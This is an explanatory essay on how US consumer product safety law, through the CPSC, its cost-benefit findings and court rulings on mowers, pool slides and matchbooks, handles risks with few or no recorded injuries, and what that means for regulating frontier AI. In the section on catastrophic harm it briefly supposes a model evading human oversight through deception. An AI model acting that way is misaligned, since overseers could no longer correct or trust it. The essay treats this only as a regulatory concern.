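# Defining safety standards for frontier AI models before harms are observed

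## Product safety standards and frontier AI models

A safety standard is a binding requirement that a product or its maker must meet before or during sale. Regulators usually write one after people get hurt. For example, infants strangled between the slats of their cribs, and a rule followed once the deaths had been counted and engineers had worked out which gaps were too wide. Many legislators and researchers now want standards for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but the catastrophes they want to prevent have not happened, so there are no cases to count. US consumer product law is a good comparison because regulators, manufacturers and judges have argued under it for more than fifty years about how much proof a safety rule needs, and what kind.

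### Hazard and risk

The boiling water in an electric kettle is a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. Severity is how bad the harm would be, which could be months of skin grafts for a toddler who pulls the kettle off the counter. Likelihood is the chance of that happening, which depends partly on whether the cord hangs over the counter's edge. Risk combines severity and likelihood. A shorter cord reduces the risk because fewer toddlers can reach it, though the hazard is unchanged. A locking lid makes the burns less severe but does little to prevent a fall.

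US law also relies on the concept of unreasonable risk, meaning a risk whose severity and likelihood together outweigh the burden of reducing it. Judges have turned this into a rough formula. If shortening a kettle's cord costs a few cents, even a modest risk of scalding can be unreasonable, but people might accept a larger risk if the only remedy were a kettle that couldn't boil water.

A regulator can estimate how often kettles hurt people from their injury record, the count of deaths and injuries drawn from hospital cases. Experts can describe the hazard a frontier model poses and argue about its severity, but they have no such record from which to estimate its likelihood.

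### Rules before sale, liability after injury

A government can require kettles to have short cords before they are sold, or it can leave the design to the maker and let the family of a scalded child sue. Under liability, officials don't need to know the right cord length, and a maker who expects to pay damages has a reason to find it. But a lawsuit requires an injured person, proof that the product caused the injury, and a defendant with enough money to pay. A company cannot pay for a loss many times larger than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. This is a strong argument for setting rules in advance when the feared loss is enormous, although someone must then judge the danger before the facts are known.

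### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an independent U.S. agency, to protect the public against unreasonable risks of injury from consumer products. The CPSC can set standards, ban products and seek recalls. It can also ask a federal court to seize a product that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death or serious injury, and it need not compare costs with benefits first.

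The CPSC does not approve products. Companies can generally sell new ones without any prior safety review, and most products have no mandatory standard, as Consumer Reports points out in *Consumer Product Safety*, a July 2026 policy brief. The public seems to expect more. In the organisation's 2023 survey of 2,089 US adults, 99 percent expected manufacturers to test household products for safety before selling them. The CPSC's latest yearly estimates, cited in the same brief, link consumer products to about 60,000 deaths and 38 million medically treated injuries.

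The law does require some testing before sale. A manufacturer whose product falls under a CPSC rule must certify, based on tests, that the product complies, and for children's products an accredited outside laboratory must do the testing. But these tests check compliance with a rule, so the rule has to be written first.

In principle, the statute allows the CPSC to set a standard for a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. It defines "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, and it allows the agency to ban a product that "will be" distributed as well as one already on sale. When writing a rule, the agency must consider the available results of research and testing. However, the CPSC's burden of proof makes it difficult to justify a standard before injuries occur.

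### What the agency must find before it can regulate

Section 2058 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* contains the procedure. The CPSC publishes a proposed rule with a preliminary account of its costs and benefits, then takes written comments and hears oral ones. If it goes ahead, it must write certain findings into the rule itself. Some are descriptive:

- the degree and nature of the risk;
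- roughly how many products the rule would cover;
- how much the public needs those products, and what the rule would do to their usefulness, price and availability;
- any way of reaching the goal with less disruption to competition and manufacturing.

Other findings are conditions, and the agency may not issue the rule without them. The 1972 Act already contained these:

- The rule is reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury.
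- The rule is in the public interest.
- If the rule is a ban, no feasible standard would protect the public adequately.

In 1981 Congress rewrote the procedure and added three more:

- The expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs.
- The rule imposes the least burdensome requirement that prevents or adequately reduces the risk.
- Where the industry has already adopted a voluntary standard on the same risk, either that standard is unlikely to reduce the risk enough or too few companies are likely to follow it.

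The 1981 conditions are the difficult ones to meet when a harm has no history. An agency can argue from engineering that a design is dangerous. But to say that a rule's benefits are in proportion to its costs, it needs some idea of how much harm the rule would prevent, and to call a requirement the least burdensome, it has to show why each milder alternative would fall short. The law allows some flexibility. The accompanying regulatory analysis must include costs and benefits that can't be expressed in money, and the benefits need only bear a "reasonable" relationship to the costs, not exceed them.

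Anyone adversely affected by a rule, and any consumer group, can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The court may uphold the rule only if substantial evidence in the record as a whole supports the findings. The Act does not define substantial evidence, and the usual definition comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Consolidated Edison v. NLRB* (1938), under which relevant evidence is substantial if a reasonable person could consider it enough to justify the conclusion. The agency therefore does not have to show that its view is the more probable one, but it must support each required finding with evidence in a record that the manufacturer's lawyers can contest. The manufacturer does not have to prove that its product is safe.

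In 1981 Congress made the procedure still more favourable to industry by requiring the CPSC to rely on voluntary standards wherever these would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply. Voluntary standards typically come from private bodies such as ASTM International, whose committees include manufacturers, consumer groups and technical experts. Under a 1990 amendment, a voluntary standard can stop a CPSC rule only if the body that wrote it has given it final approval.

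In 1981 Congress also struck out the CPSC's power to set requirements for a product's composition, design or construction, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. This change gets less attention but may matter more for AI. The agency can still set performance requirements and require warnings and instructions. For example, it can require that a kettle stay upright under a given push, but it cannot prescribe the shape of the base. Many proposals for frontier AI concern the developer's conduct, such as how it guards its models against theft or which tests it runs before release. Such requirements would fit badly into a CPSC standard, even if the agency could prove every finding.

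These conditions bind the agency, but Congress can lift them. For durable nursery products such as cribs, a 2008 law orders the CPSC to turn voluntary standards into mandatory ones, and to make them stricter where that would further reduce the risk of injury. The CPSC does not have to make the ordinary findings for these rules or meet the special requirement that substantial evidence support them. In other cases Congress has written the rule itself. In 1990 it made a private safety standard mandatory for automatic garage door openers, and in 2022 it banned padded crib bumpers and inclined infant sleepers. A legislature could likewise create a frontier AI standard without requiring the 1981 findings.

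### Frontier models and catastrophic harm

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers need a definition that is easier to check, so they have mostly relied on the amount of computing power used in training. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the main attempts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. The final version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, kept that figure and added a training cost of more than $100 million. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and regulators can also include a model below it based on its capabilities.

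Developers can estimate how much computing power training will use before it starts, so they know early whether a law with a computing-power threshold will apply to them. But computing power is only an indirect measure of a model's abilities, which are themselves only an indirect measure of its risk. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match older models above it.

Executive Order 14110 also contained a definition based on what a model can do, and it sets out the main routes by which people fear a catastrophe:

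- **Weapons.** A model could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, acquire or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Cyberattack.** A model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets.
- **Loss of control.** A model could evade human oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Loss of control is the danger least like anything in product law because, unlike weapons and most cyberattacks, it does not require a person who intends harm. The order's drafters also counted a model as dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching its unsafe abilities. They were defining a hazard, and they treated the size of the risk, which depends on whether the safeguards hold, as a separate question.

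Catastrophic harm here means harm on the scale defined in state frontier AI laws, such as dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. By the CPSC's estimates, consumer products are linked to far more deaths than that every week, but those deaths come one or two at a time from millions of separate objects, so statisticians can estimate their frequency. A single AI catastrophe could exceed the threshold with no earlier deaths as a warning.

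### Does the Act cover AI models?

The comparison between frontier models and products such as kettles and cribs is an analogy. The CPSC does not regulate frontier models and probably could not. Its jurisdiction depends largely on the definition of "consumer product", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018), a legal analysis for members of Congress. The statute covers "any article, or component part thereof" that a company produces or distributes for sale to consumers or for their personal use, at home, at school, in recreation "or otherwise". It excludes several goods that have their own regulatory regimes, including cars, aircraft, drugs, food and pesticides. Neither the general definition nor the list of exclusions mentions software.

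There are arguments for and against treating frontier models as consumer products under the Act. More than a billion people use AI, many of them at home, and the phrase "or otherwise" in the definition is very broad. But "article" most naturally means a physical thing, and someone who types a question to a chatbot does not take possession of anything, because the model stays on the company's computers. Many frontier models also go to businesses, and the Act excludes articles that do not customarily reach consumers.

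CPSC staff wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) that no statute directed or authorised the agency to regulate AI applications specifically, but that it could regulate consumer products with AI built in. The commissioners had neither reviewed nor accepted the report. Staff also noted that a product that learns from its owner, or changes with an over-the-air update, may no longer match the version tested in the laboratory, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce what went wrong. The same problems can arise whenever a developer updates a frontier model after release.

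By 2026 the agency had stated the limits of its authority more firmly. In *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, the published text of a speech to the toy industry, Feldman (2026) said that the CPSC is "not a content regulator" and that its mandate has always meant physical injury. He ruled out psychological harm, and also physical harm whose proximate cause is not the "physical characteristics or operation" of a product. He claimed authority over toys that contain AI but did not mention standalone models. On his reading, a chatbot that explained how to grow a pathogen would almost certainly fall outside the Act, because the injury would come from information and from what a person did with it. A model that broke into a hospital's network on its own would be a closer case, since "operation" might cover it, but only if the model counted as an article.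 An August 2026 AI strategy by CPSC staff covers the agency's own use of AI, for jobs such as sorting injury reports and screening imports, and does not address whether the Act covers standalone models.

Feldman also told the toy makers that the agency's injury surveillance had found no evidence of AI in toys injuring children. Some legislators are unwilling to wait for such evidence. *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (Retail Consumer Products Law, 2026) describes a February 2026 bill that would make manufacturers assess the safety of an AI toy before selling it in the state, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. Mary Boyle, a former CPSC commissioner, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Mary T Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act* that the agency should help set standards for AI-enabled products "to prevent harm before it becomes widespread", and that it would first have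 to build up its capacity for data collection and technical analysis.

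## Injury records and the cost-benefit test

To show that a rule's benefits are in reasonable proportion to its costs, the CPSC's economists usually start by counting injuries and then estimate their cost in dollars. They rely heavily for the count on the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which the agency has run since 1972.

### From emergency rooms to national estimates

NEISS collects cases from about 100 of the more than 5,000 U.S. hospitals with emergency departments, according to the CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions*. To choose them, statisticians group hospitals by location and emergency department size, with a separate group for children's hospitals, and draw a random sample from each group. Coders then search the sampled hospitals' emergency records for injuries that involve a consumer product.

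Each case has a weight, the number of cases nationwide that it represents, and the sum of the weights is the national estimate. Suppose a group contains 2,000 hospitals and 40 of them are in the sample. Each sampled hospital represents 50, so one mower injury there counts as 50. If eight of the 40 stop reporting, the weight rises to 62.5 to compensate. The weighting formula in the CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* includes both steps and a further ratio adjustment. The correction for missing hospitals matters because only about 70 hospitals in 36 states were taking part by August 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026).

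A different sample of hospitals would give a somewhat different estimate. The CPSC measures this uncertainty with the coefficient of variation, the typical sampling error as a fraction of the estimate. For an estimate of 100,000 injuries and a coefficient of 0.09, the 95 percent confidence interval is 100,000 ± (1.96 × 100,000 × 0.09), or 82,360 to 117,640. The agency treats an estimate as potentially unreliable if it is below 1,200 injuries, if it comes from fewer than 20 actual cases, or if the coefficient exceeds 0.33. Its public website does not show these estimates. A product could therefore send 1,000 people a year to hospital without the agency having an estimate it considers reliable.

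NEISS also counts injuries "associated with" a product, whether or not the product caused them. Stairs, ramps, landings and floors accounted for 3,101,789 injuries in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*, and presumably many of those people fell on stairs that had no defect. CPSC investigators study some cases in depth to find out how accidents happen, but these cases are not a representative sample.

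The CPSC plans to replace its injury surveillance system with a new one, NEISS-R, by the beginning of 2027. According to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System*, 100 hospitals across all 50 states would send electronic records to a contractor, raising the number of records from about 400,000 a year to roughly 2 million. Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* that hospital lawyers have questioned the agency's authority to collect identifiable patient data on this scale. Four Democratic members of Congress also warned that the changes could affect CPSC rulemaking, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky and Blumenthal Lead Call for Trump Administration to Halt Program* (2026). A larger sample should help the agency notice rare injuries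 sooner, but still only after people have been hurt.

### From injuries to dollars

Many injured people go to a doctor's office or clinic instead of an emergency room. The CPSC estimates their number with ratios that depend on the diagnosis, the injured body part, and the patient's age and sex. These ratios are part of its Injury Cost Model, which also assigns a dollar cost to non-fatal injuries. According to *The Consumer Product Safety Commission's Revised Injury Cost Model*, that cost covers medical treatment, lost work, and pain and suffering. For deaths, the agency uses a separate figure, the value of a statistical life.

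### The lawn-mower standard

In 1979 the CPSC issued a safety standard for walk-behind power mowers. Shields had to keep a foot-shaped probe away from the blade, the blade had to stop within three seconds of the operator letting go of the handle, and a label had to warn people to keep their hands and feet away. Manufacturers challenged the standard in court, so there is a detailed public account of the arithmetic in the Fifth Circuit's *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980):

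1. NEISS data for 1977 pointed to about 77,000 blade injuries a year. In about 9,900 of them someone lost at least one finger or toe.
2. The injuries cost an estimated $253 million a year, or about $3,300 each.
3. Consumers were using some 40 million mowers, so the chance that a given mower would injure someone in a year was about 1 in 520.
4. Dividing $3,300 by 520 gives about $6.35. This is the expected harm per mower per year, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.
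5. The CPSC predicted that the standard would cut this cost by 83 percent, saving about $5.30 a year.
6. The safety features would add $35 to the price of a mower. Over an eight-year life, that comes to about $4.40 a year.
7. The owner of a new mower would therefore gain about $0.90 a year.

Nationwide, the CPSC expected the standard to cost $189 million a year and to prevent $211 million a year in injury costs once every mower complied.

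On these figures, the benefits only narrowly exceeded the costs. Owners would have lost money if the standard had prevented less than about 69 percent of the injury cost. But the CPSC had left out pain and suffering and the lost use of amputated fingers and toes. John Hayward, a consumer who thought the standard too weak, argued that the agency should have put a dollar value on pain and suffering. The court did not decide whether the agency had to, because the benefits exceeded the costs without it.

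The Outdoor Power Equipment Institute, the manufacturers' trade association, also disputed the calculation. It argued that owners would replace only about an eighth of the country's mowers each year, so full compliance would take eight years. By the Institute's estimate, the average injury cost per mower would fall only from $6.35 to $5.65 in the first year, so consumers would pay $4.40 to save $0.70.

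The judges found that the Institute had wrongly spread the savings over all 40 million mowers, including old ones whose owners paid nothing. Only buyers of new mowers would pay the $4.40, and they would get the full $5.30 benefit from the first year. This seems clearly right, because when an eighth of the mowers have been replaced, owners bear an eighth of the eventual yearly costs and get an eighth of the eventual yearly savings, so the ratio is the same as it will be once all of them have been replaced.

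The Institute also called the $253 million figure unreliable, saying that an earlier CPSC report had put the cost of all power mower accidents at $93 million. The judges searched the 35,000-page record and could not find that estimate. The CPSC had raised its cost estimates during the proceeding, partly because medical prices were rising and partly because a study by the Stanford Research Institute had criticised its earlier methods for ignoring victims' ages and the severity of their injuries. The manufacturers' own association had commissioned that study. The court upheld nearly all of the standard, but struck down a foot-probe test at the chute where cut grass comes out, for lack of injury data.

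### The value of a statistical life

The mower calculation covered injuries only. When a rule would prevent deaths, economists estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. In an example from the CPSC's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024), 10,000 people would each pay $900 to lower their risk of death that year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, and that amount is called the value of a statistical life. It measures what the group would pay to reduce risk, not the worth of a particular person's life, since no one knows which of the 10,000 would have died.

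Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from the labour market, where workers tend to earn more for riskier jobs. Researchers also survey people about what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. US agencies have used similar values: $11.0 million at the Environmental Protection Agency, $12.5 million at the Department of Transportation and $12.3 million at the Department of Health and Human Services, all in 2022 dollars.

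In 2024 the CPSC set its own figure at $13.0 million for an adult and $26.0 million for anyone under 18. Children don't earn wages, so the agency relied on surveys, mostly of parents. It found five suitable publications, which put the value of reducing a child's risk at 1.2 to 2.9 times the adult value. It chose the rough midpoint and argued that a single value for all ages underestimated the benefits of rules that protect children. It also considered varying the value with each year of a child's age, but worried that some forecasts would then be based on only a few recorded deaths.

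Richard Trumka, then a commissioner, wrote in a CPSC (2024) statement that the change would make it easier to pass rules to protect children. Critics opposed the change for that reason. The Toy Association called the doubling an exaggeration, and the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Thomas Kniesner argued that a few surveys about hypothetical choices were too weak a basis for it.

The CPSC, by then under Feldman, withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the agency said that no other agency doubled the value for children. It described the evidence as a handful of surveys of unrepresentative groups, such as parents in Milan and Orlando, about deaths from illnesses such as cancer. None concerned product injuries. The agency also objected that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday, and it feared that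 courts would strike down rules that relied on the doubling, or that the public would suspect it of inflating benefits to get the rules it wanted.

The criticism of the evidence is partly justified. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote one of the reviews behind the doubling, had told the CPSC that the ratio was uncertain and needed more research. But all five publications put the value for children above that for adults, and the CPSC had pointed out in 2024 that leaving out the foreign studies would have raised the midpoint to 2.25. So there is little evidence for a ratio of exactly one either. One complaint in the withdrawal notice, that the guidance never defined a child's age, appears to be wrong, since the 2024 document set the limit at 18.

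Doubling the value assigned to preventing a child's death can decide whether a rule passes, even when economists agree on every death in the record. At the 2024 figures, preventing ten child deaths a year was worth $260 million with the doubling and is worth $130 million without it.

### When nobody has been hurt

The mower calculation has four inputs:

**Net benefit = (frequency × severity × effectiveness) − cost**

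Expected harm is frequency times severity, and effectiveness is the share of that harm the remedy prevents. For mowers, the net benefit is (1/520 × $3,300 × 0.83) − $4.40, or about $0.90 a year.

| Input | Lawn mowers | A hazard that has never hurt anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 injury a year per 520 mowers | No count to estimate it from |
| Severity | About $3,300 per injury | Estimates from similar harms or imagined scenarios |
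| Effectiveness | 83 percent of injury costs | Tests against the accidents that engineers foresee |
| Cost | $4.40 per mower per year | Engineering and price estimates, as for mowers |

Frequency is the largest gap. If NEISS contains no cases for a product, the product may be safe or new, or the injury may be too rare to have appeared yet. Because the inputs are multiplied together, an error in the frequency changes the expected harm by the same proportion. Suppose a frontier model could cause a billion-dollar disaster, and a safeguard costing $1 million a year would remove the risk. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 a year, the expected harm is $10 million a year, and the safeguard costs a tenth of the harm it prevents. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $10,000 a year, and the safeguard costs 100 times as much as the harm it prevents. The CPSC could also observe 40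 million fairly similar mowers in ordinary use, whereas there are only a few frontier models at any time, and developers keep changing them.

Severity is easier to estimate before any injuries have occurred. At $13 million per life, for example, a disaster that killed 50 people would count as a $650 million loss, excluding injuries and property damage. But the mower figure was an average over thousands of real injuries, most of them cuts. For a disaster that has never happened, someone has to choose which scenario to price, and the plausible ones may differ enormously in severity.

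Researchers can measure part of a remedy's effectiveness before anyone is injured. To choose the three-second limit, the CPSC used experiments that timed how long people took to reach the blade after letting go of the handle. The Fifth Circuit noted that in one experiment, five people took an average of 2.81 seconds at a casual pace and 1.79 seconds when they hurried. But the agency knew what to time because it had learned from past injuries that people hurt themselves by reaching towards a moving blade. With a new hazard, testers have to guess how the harm will happen, and a safeguard that stops one route to it may not stop another.

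The cost of a remedy is usually the easiest input to estimate. In 1977 the mower manufacturers estimated that a three-second brake system would cost $34.50 for a typical petrol mower with a manual starter, almost the same as the CPSC's later figure of $35 for the whole standard. An AI developer could also estimate what extra testing or a delayed release would cost. A regulator might then have to defend a guess about benefits against a well-documented estimate of costs.

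The court could dismiss the industry's objection because mower buyers would both pay for the safety features and get the savings. With a frontier model, the developer and its customers would pay for the safeguards, but most of the people protected from, say, an engineered pathogen might never have used the model. Comparing costs and savings for each buyer would miss nearly all the benefit, so the regulator would have to add up costs and benefits across society. The U.S. Code already requires the CPSC to identify who is likely to receive a rule's benefits and who is likely to bear its costs.

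An economist who doesn't know how often a harm occurs can also calculate how likely it would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. This is called break-even analysis. Someone still has to judge whether the harm is actually that likely.

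## Court rulings on products with few or no recorded injuries

In the 1970s several manufacturers and one cyclist went to court over Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rules for products that had hurt few people or nobody. The judges had to decide how much proof the agency needed. They struck down many of the requirements but explained what evidence would have satisfied them, and they upheld a few without any injury count.

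### The balancing test

The cyclist was John Forester. In *Forester v. CPSC* (1977) he challenged sixteen provisions of the agency's bicycle regulations, arguing that it had not shown that each would remove a significant source of injuries. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, replied that the CPSC did not need a precise "body count". It had to weigh the severity of the possible injury, multiplied by its likelihood, against the harm the rule would do to manufacturers and consumers:

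**likelihood × severity ≥ burden of the rule**

The Fifth Circuit (1978) applied the same test to the Consumer Product Safety Act in *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC*. It counted higher prices, lost usefulness and reduced availability as part of a standard's burden. It used an example from a 1972 Senate report, in which the risk from a sharp knife may be reasonable because dulling the blade would make the knife safe but useless. The risk might be unreasonable if the same knife were part of a child's cutlery set.

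The *Forester* judges compared their test to one from tort law, which governs compensation for injuries. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the resulting loss (L), or B < PL. The arithmetic is the same, but a court hearing a negligence claim knows that the hazard was real and how bad the injury was, because the accident has already happened, while an agency writing a rule in advance may not know either.

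The inequality also assumes that the rule removes the whole risk. If the rule removes only part of it, the left-hand side must include the effectiveness term from the mower calculation.

Forester lost on most of his sixteen points. The court upheld a requirement to cap or treat the ends of control cables because the remedy costs very little, even though frayed cables cause only minor punctures. It also upheld a strength requirement for drive chains, although broken chains were not known to be hurting cyclists. The CPSC had attributed the lack of breakages to the fact that manufacturers already followed an international standard requiring the same strength. The court sent back a ban on protruding parts because the CPSC had not considered how many useful parts it would prohibit.

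The court decided *Forester* under an older law, the Federal Hazardous Substances Act, and asked only whether the agency's choices were rational. Under the 1972 Act, the CPSC must support its rules with substantial evidence, which is a harder standard to meet.

### Party horns and the bite machine

*Clever Idea Co., Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Com'n* (Eastern District of New York, 1974), also a case under the older law, concerned paper party horns with plastic mouthpieces. Clever Idea had sold about 60 million of them over almost 30 years, and a second company, Jet Industries, had sold roughly 2.5 million. Neither the companies nor the government's witnesses knew of any complaints. The CPSC banned the horns anyway because they had failed a simulated bite test.

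The test relied on work by Wilton Krogman, an anthropologist who had measured how hard children aged three to six can bite. Many exceeded 100 pounds of force, but only for a fraction of a second. The agency's machine squeezed a toy between two thin metal strips, raised the force to 100 pounds over five seconds and held it there for ten. Krogman, testifying for the CPSC, conceded that a set of teeth in a properly moulded jaw might imitate a child better. Human teeth do not meet in an exact plane as the strips did. In the tests, some of the older mouthpieces survived 100 pounds, others gave way above 64, and some newer ones from Jet withstood only 10 to 33.

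Judge Platt temporarily blocked the ban. He doubted the machine, and he found it hard to believe that a dangerous toy could have gone through so many years of children's parties without one complaint. But he also relied heavily on the CPSC's failure to formally adopt the bite test or let the public comment on it. In *Aqua Slide*, the Fifth Circuit cited the case as a failure to prove that any risk existed, but Platt's reliance on the procedural fault makes it weaker authority for that point.

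If every injury had led to a complaint, a clean record across 60 million horns would put the risk of injury below about 1 in 20 million per horn, with 95 percent confidence. (When there are no cases in a large number of trials, the upper limit on the risk is roughly three divided by the number of trials.) But a parent whose child cut a lip on a party horn would probably just have thrown the horn away. The government remained interested in the subject, and four years later Wu (1978) reported on it to the CPSC in *An Evaluation of Children's Biting Strength for Toy Safety Criteria*.

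### Paralysis on swimming-pool slides

The CPSC's first safety standard under the 1972 Act covered swimming-pool slides. Aqua Slide, which had made 95 percent of the 350,000 slides then in use, had asked for a standard because it feared a ban or a forced buy-back. It then challenged parts of the standard in court.

Adults using a pool slide for the first time risked paralysis if they went down headfirst on their bellies. A bad entry could swing the body round so fast that the head hit the bottom before the arms could protect it. The CPSC found 11 cases of paralysis in six years. By the pool industry's figures, the risk to slide users was about one in 10 million, lower than the average person's risk of being killed by lightning.

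That figure sounds negligible partly because it is calculated per user. Eleven cases in six years among 350,000 slides is about one case a year for every 190,000 slides. If paralysis is as costly as a death, which the CPSC currently values at $13 million, the expected harm is about $68 per slide per year. A sign that prevented a tenth of the cases would be worth nearly $7 a year to the people using each slide.

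The judges accepted that an injury's severity could outweigh its low probability, though they did not do this calculation. They wrote that for an injury so terrible, virtually any standard that actually promised to reduce the risk would seem reasonably necessary, but they were not persuaded that this standard did.

The standard required warning signs only on new slides, although about ten times as many slides were already in use as manufacturers made in a year. The CPSC had not tested its signs. A member of the industry committee had spent two days testing an earlier version, and reported that few readers did more than glance at it and that it would be of "limited effectiveness". Some of the people in the accident reports, including one who had dived through a hoop, would probably have ignored any sign.

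The agency also recommended putting large slides in deep water, where a slider was less likely to hit the bottom but a child was more likely to drown. To discourage children, it required a chain on the ladder. Only an industry consultant had tested the chain, by trying it on his neighbours' children in his back garden. He thought it would serve as a warning, but apparently did not think it would stop a child from climbing.

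The court struck down the requirements for the signs, the chain and the installation instructions, and left the rest of the standard in force. The judges said that expert opinion must rest on more than "casual observation and speculation". They added that expert opinion alone might have been enough if the chain had been impossible to test. This remark could matter for frontier AI, since nobody can test a safeguard against a real catastrophe. But developers can test many safeguards at least in part, and their lawyers would point out any test that a regulator had skipped.

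The evidence on costs was also weak. CPSC staff expected the standard to reduce sales by 20 percent over six years, but they based this estimate on interviews with people in the industry rather than on buyers' reactions. The agency published the estimate after the public comment period had closed. The signs also mentioned paralysis without giving the odds, and the judges worried that this would scare off buyers who would have accepted the risk if they had known how small it was.

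Judge Wisdom agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had asked for too much testing. The CPSC's theory was that some people read warning signs and act on them, and he thought this needed "little, if any, empirical support" for adults and teenagers on their first slide. Evidence that some people would ignore the signs showed only that the benefit was limited, and the Act required the agency to reduce an unreasonable risk, not to eliminate it. He voted against the signs because the agency had no reliable evidence of what they would cost in lost sales.

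Wisdom seems to have been right about the signs' effectiveness. A remedy that works one time in ten can still pass the balancing test if it is cheap enough, but the majority often wrote as if a weak remedy were unproven. However, his argument depends on everyone already knowing roughly how people respond to signs, so it would help less with a new kind of safeguard on a new kind of machine.

### Matchbooks and speculative risks

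Later in 1978, a New Hampshire matchbook manufacturer challenged another CPSC standard in *D. D. Bean & Sons Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. The First Circuit considered each hazard separately, asking first whether the evidence showed that the hazard was real, and then whether the requirement would reduce it at a reasonable cost.

| Hazard | Evidence of injury | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
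| Whole matchbook catches fire | A sizable number of people a year | Requirements upheld |
| Match sheds fragments | About a third of reported match injuries | Visual checks upheld, performance tests struck down |
| Match lights late | Two cases, both from the mid-1960s | Struck down |
| Matchstick splits | None | Struck down |
| Match glows after going out | One case, barely described | Struck down |
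| Flame reappears | None | Struck down |

The private body that drafted the standard had appealed to "common sense" about the reappearing flame, but the judges said this was not evidence. They held that an unreasonable risk presupposes "a real, and not a speculative, risk", and that the agency must demonstrate that risk before it regulates.

The court required much less evidence for the CPSC's remedy for burning matchbooks, which was to put the striking surface on the back, away from the match heads. The CPSC had no detailed data showing that this was safer, but the court found the benefit obvious. The change would also cost the industry less than $1 million once, compared with several million dollars every year for the performance tests.

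Flying match fragments were a real hazard, but nobody knew what caused them. Manufacturers blamed damp, rough handling and the way people struck their matches, none of which a factory test would catch. In a memo, a CPSC staff member estimated that people lit 73 million matches for each reported eye injury, and guessed that one fragment in a thousand hit an eye. On those figures, about one match in 73,000 sheds a fragment (the memo gives 7,300, apparently a slip). The staff member thought it virtually impossible to verify such a low rate through a certification programme. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 73,000, a tester would have to strike about 220,000 matches without any of them shedding a fragment.

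The First Circuit's ruling against the afterglow requirement is harder to defend. The court noted that there were hardly any injuries because the whole industry already treated its matches to prevent afterglow, and said the case for a rule might be stronger if manufacturers stopped. In *Forester*, the bicycle chains had a clean record for the same reason, and the D.C. Circuit let the requirement stand. The First Circuit reasonably worried about making companies pay for tests that might change nothing. But if voluntary precautions are preventing injuries, a regulator that must show injuries before acting has to wait for some company to drop those precautions. AI developers could create the same difficulty by voluntarily restricting dangerous uses of their models.

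### One injury at the discharge chute

In 1980 the Fifth Circuit struck the foot-probe test for the discharge chute from the lawn-mower standard. The test rested on very little injury data. In a CPSC study of 36 foot injuries from mower blades, only one person had put a foot into the chute while holding the handle. The sample was not random, and the judges refused to draw any statistical conclusion from a single incident. Even in a random sample, one case in 36 would be consistent with a true share of such injuries anywhere from under 0.1 percent to about 14 percent. The industry's voluntary standard already required a probe at the chute, but the court held that this did not prove the need for one.

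In the same opinion, the judges wrote that even "a very remote possibility" of an extremely severe injury could be an unreasonable risk, if the standard would effectively reduce it without unduly raising the product's price or making it less available or useful. For less severe injuries, the agency must prove a greater likelihood. The judges decided that broken feet and amputated toes were serious, but not grave enough for the agency to regulate without evidence of how often they happened.

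The judges did not require such evidence about the strength of the shields. The manufacturers pointed out that few people were known to have been hurt by weak shields. But most mowers did not yet have the required shields, so such injuries could not become common until the standard took effect. Since the danger from the blade was well documented, the CPSC could make sure that the shields would hold up. The judges repeated *Forester*'s quotation from a 1969 Senate report, which called it "primitive" to wait for deaths and lost limbs when an injury is clearly coming. They explained that an agency may not rely on common sense to establish that a risk exists, but that it has considerable discretion over the remedy.

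The CPSC also did not need separate injury data for three-wheeled mowers or mowers with plastic blades, because nothing in the record suggested that they would injure people differently. By the same reasoning, evidence about one frontier model might support a rule for its successors. If developers reply that a new model is different because it is more capable, that difference is a reason to expect more danger.

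### Defects in General Motors cars

In *Aqua Slide* the Fifth Circuit acknowledged that judges had sometimes found remote risks unreasonable, and cited two cases about General Motors cars. Both arose under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects.

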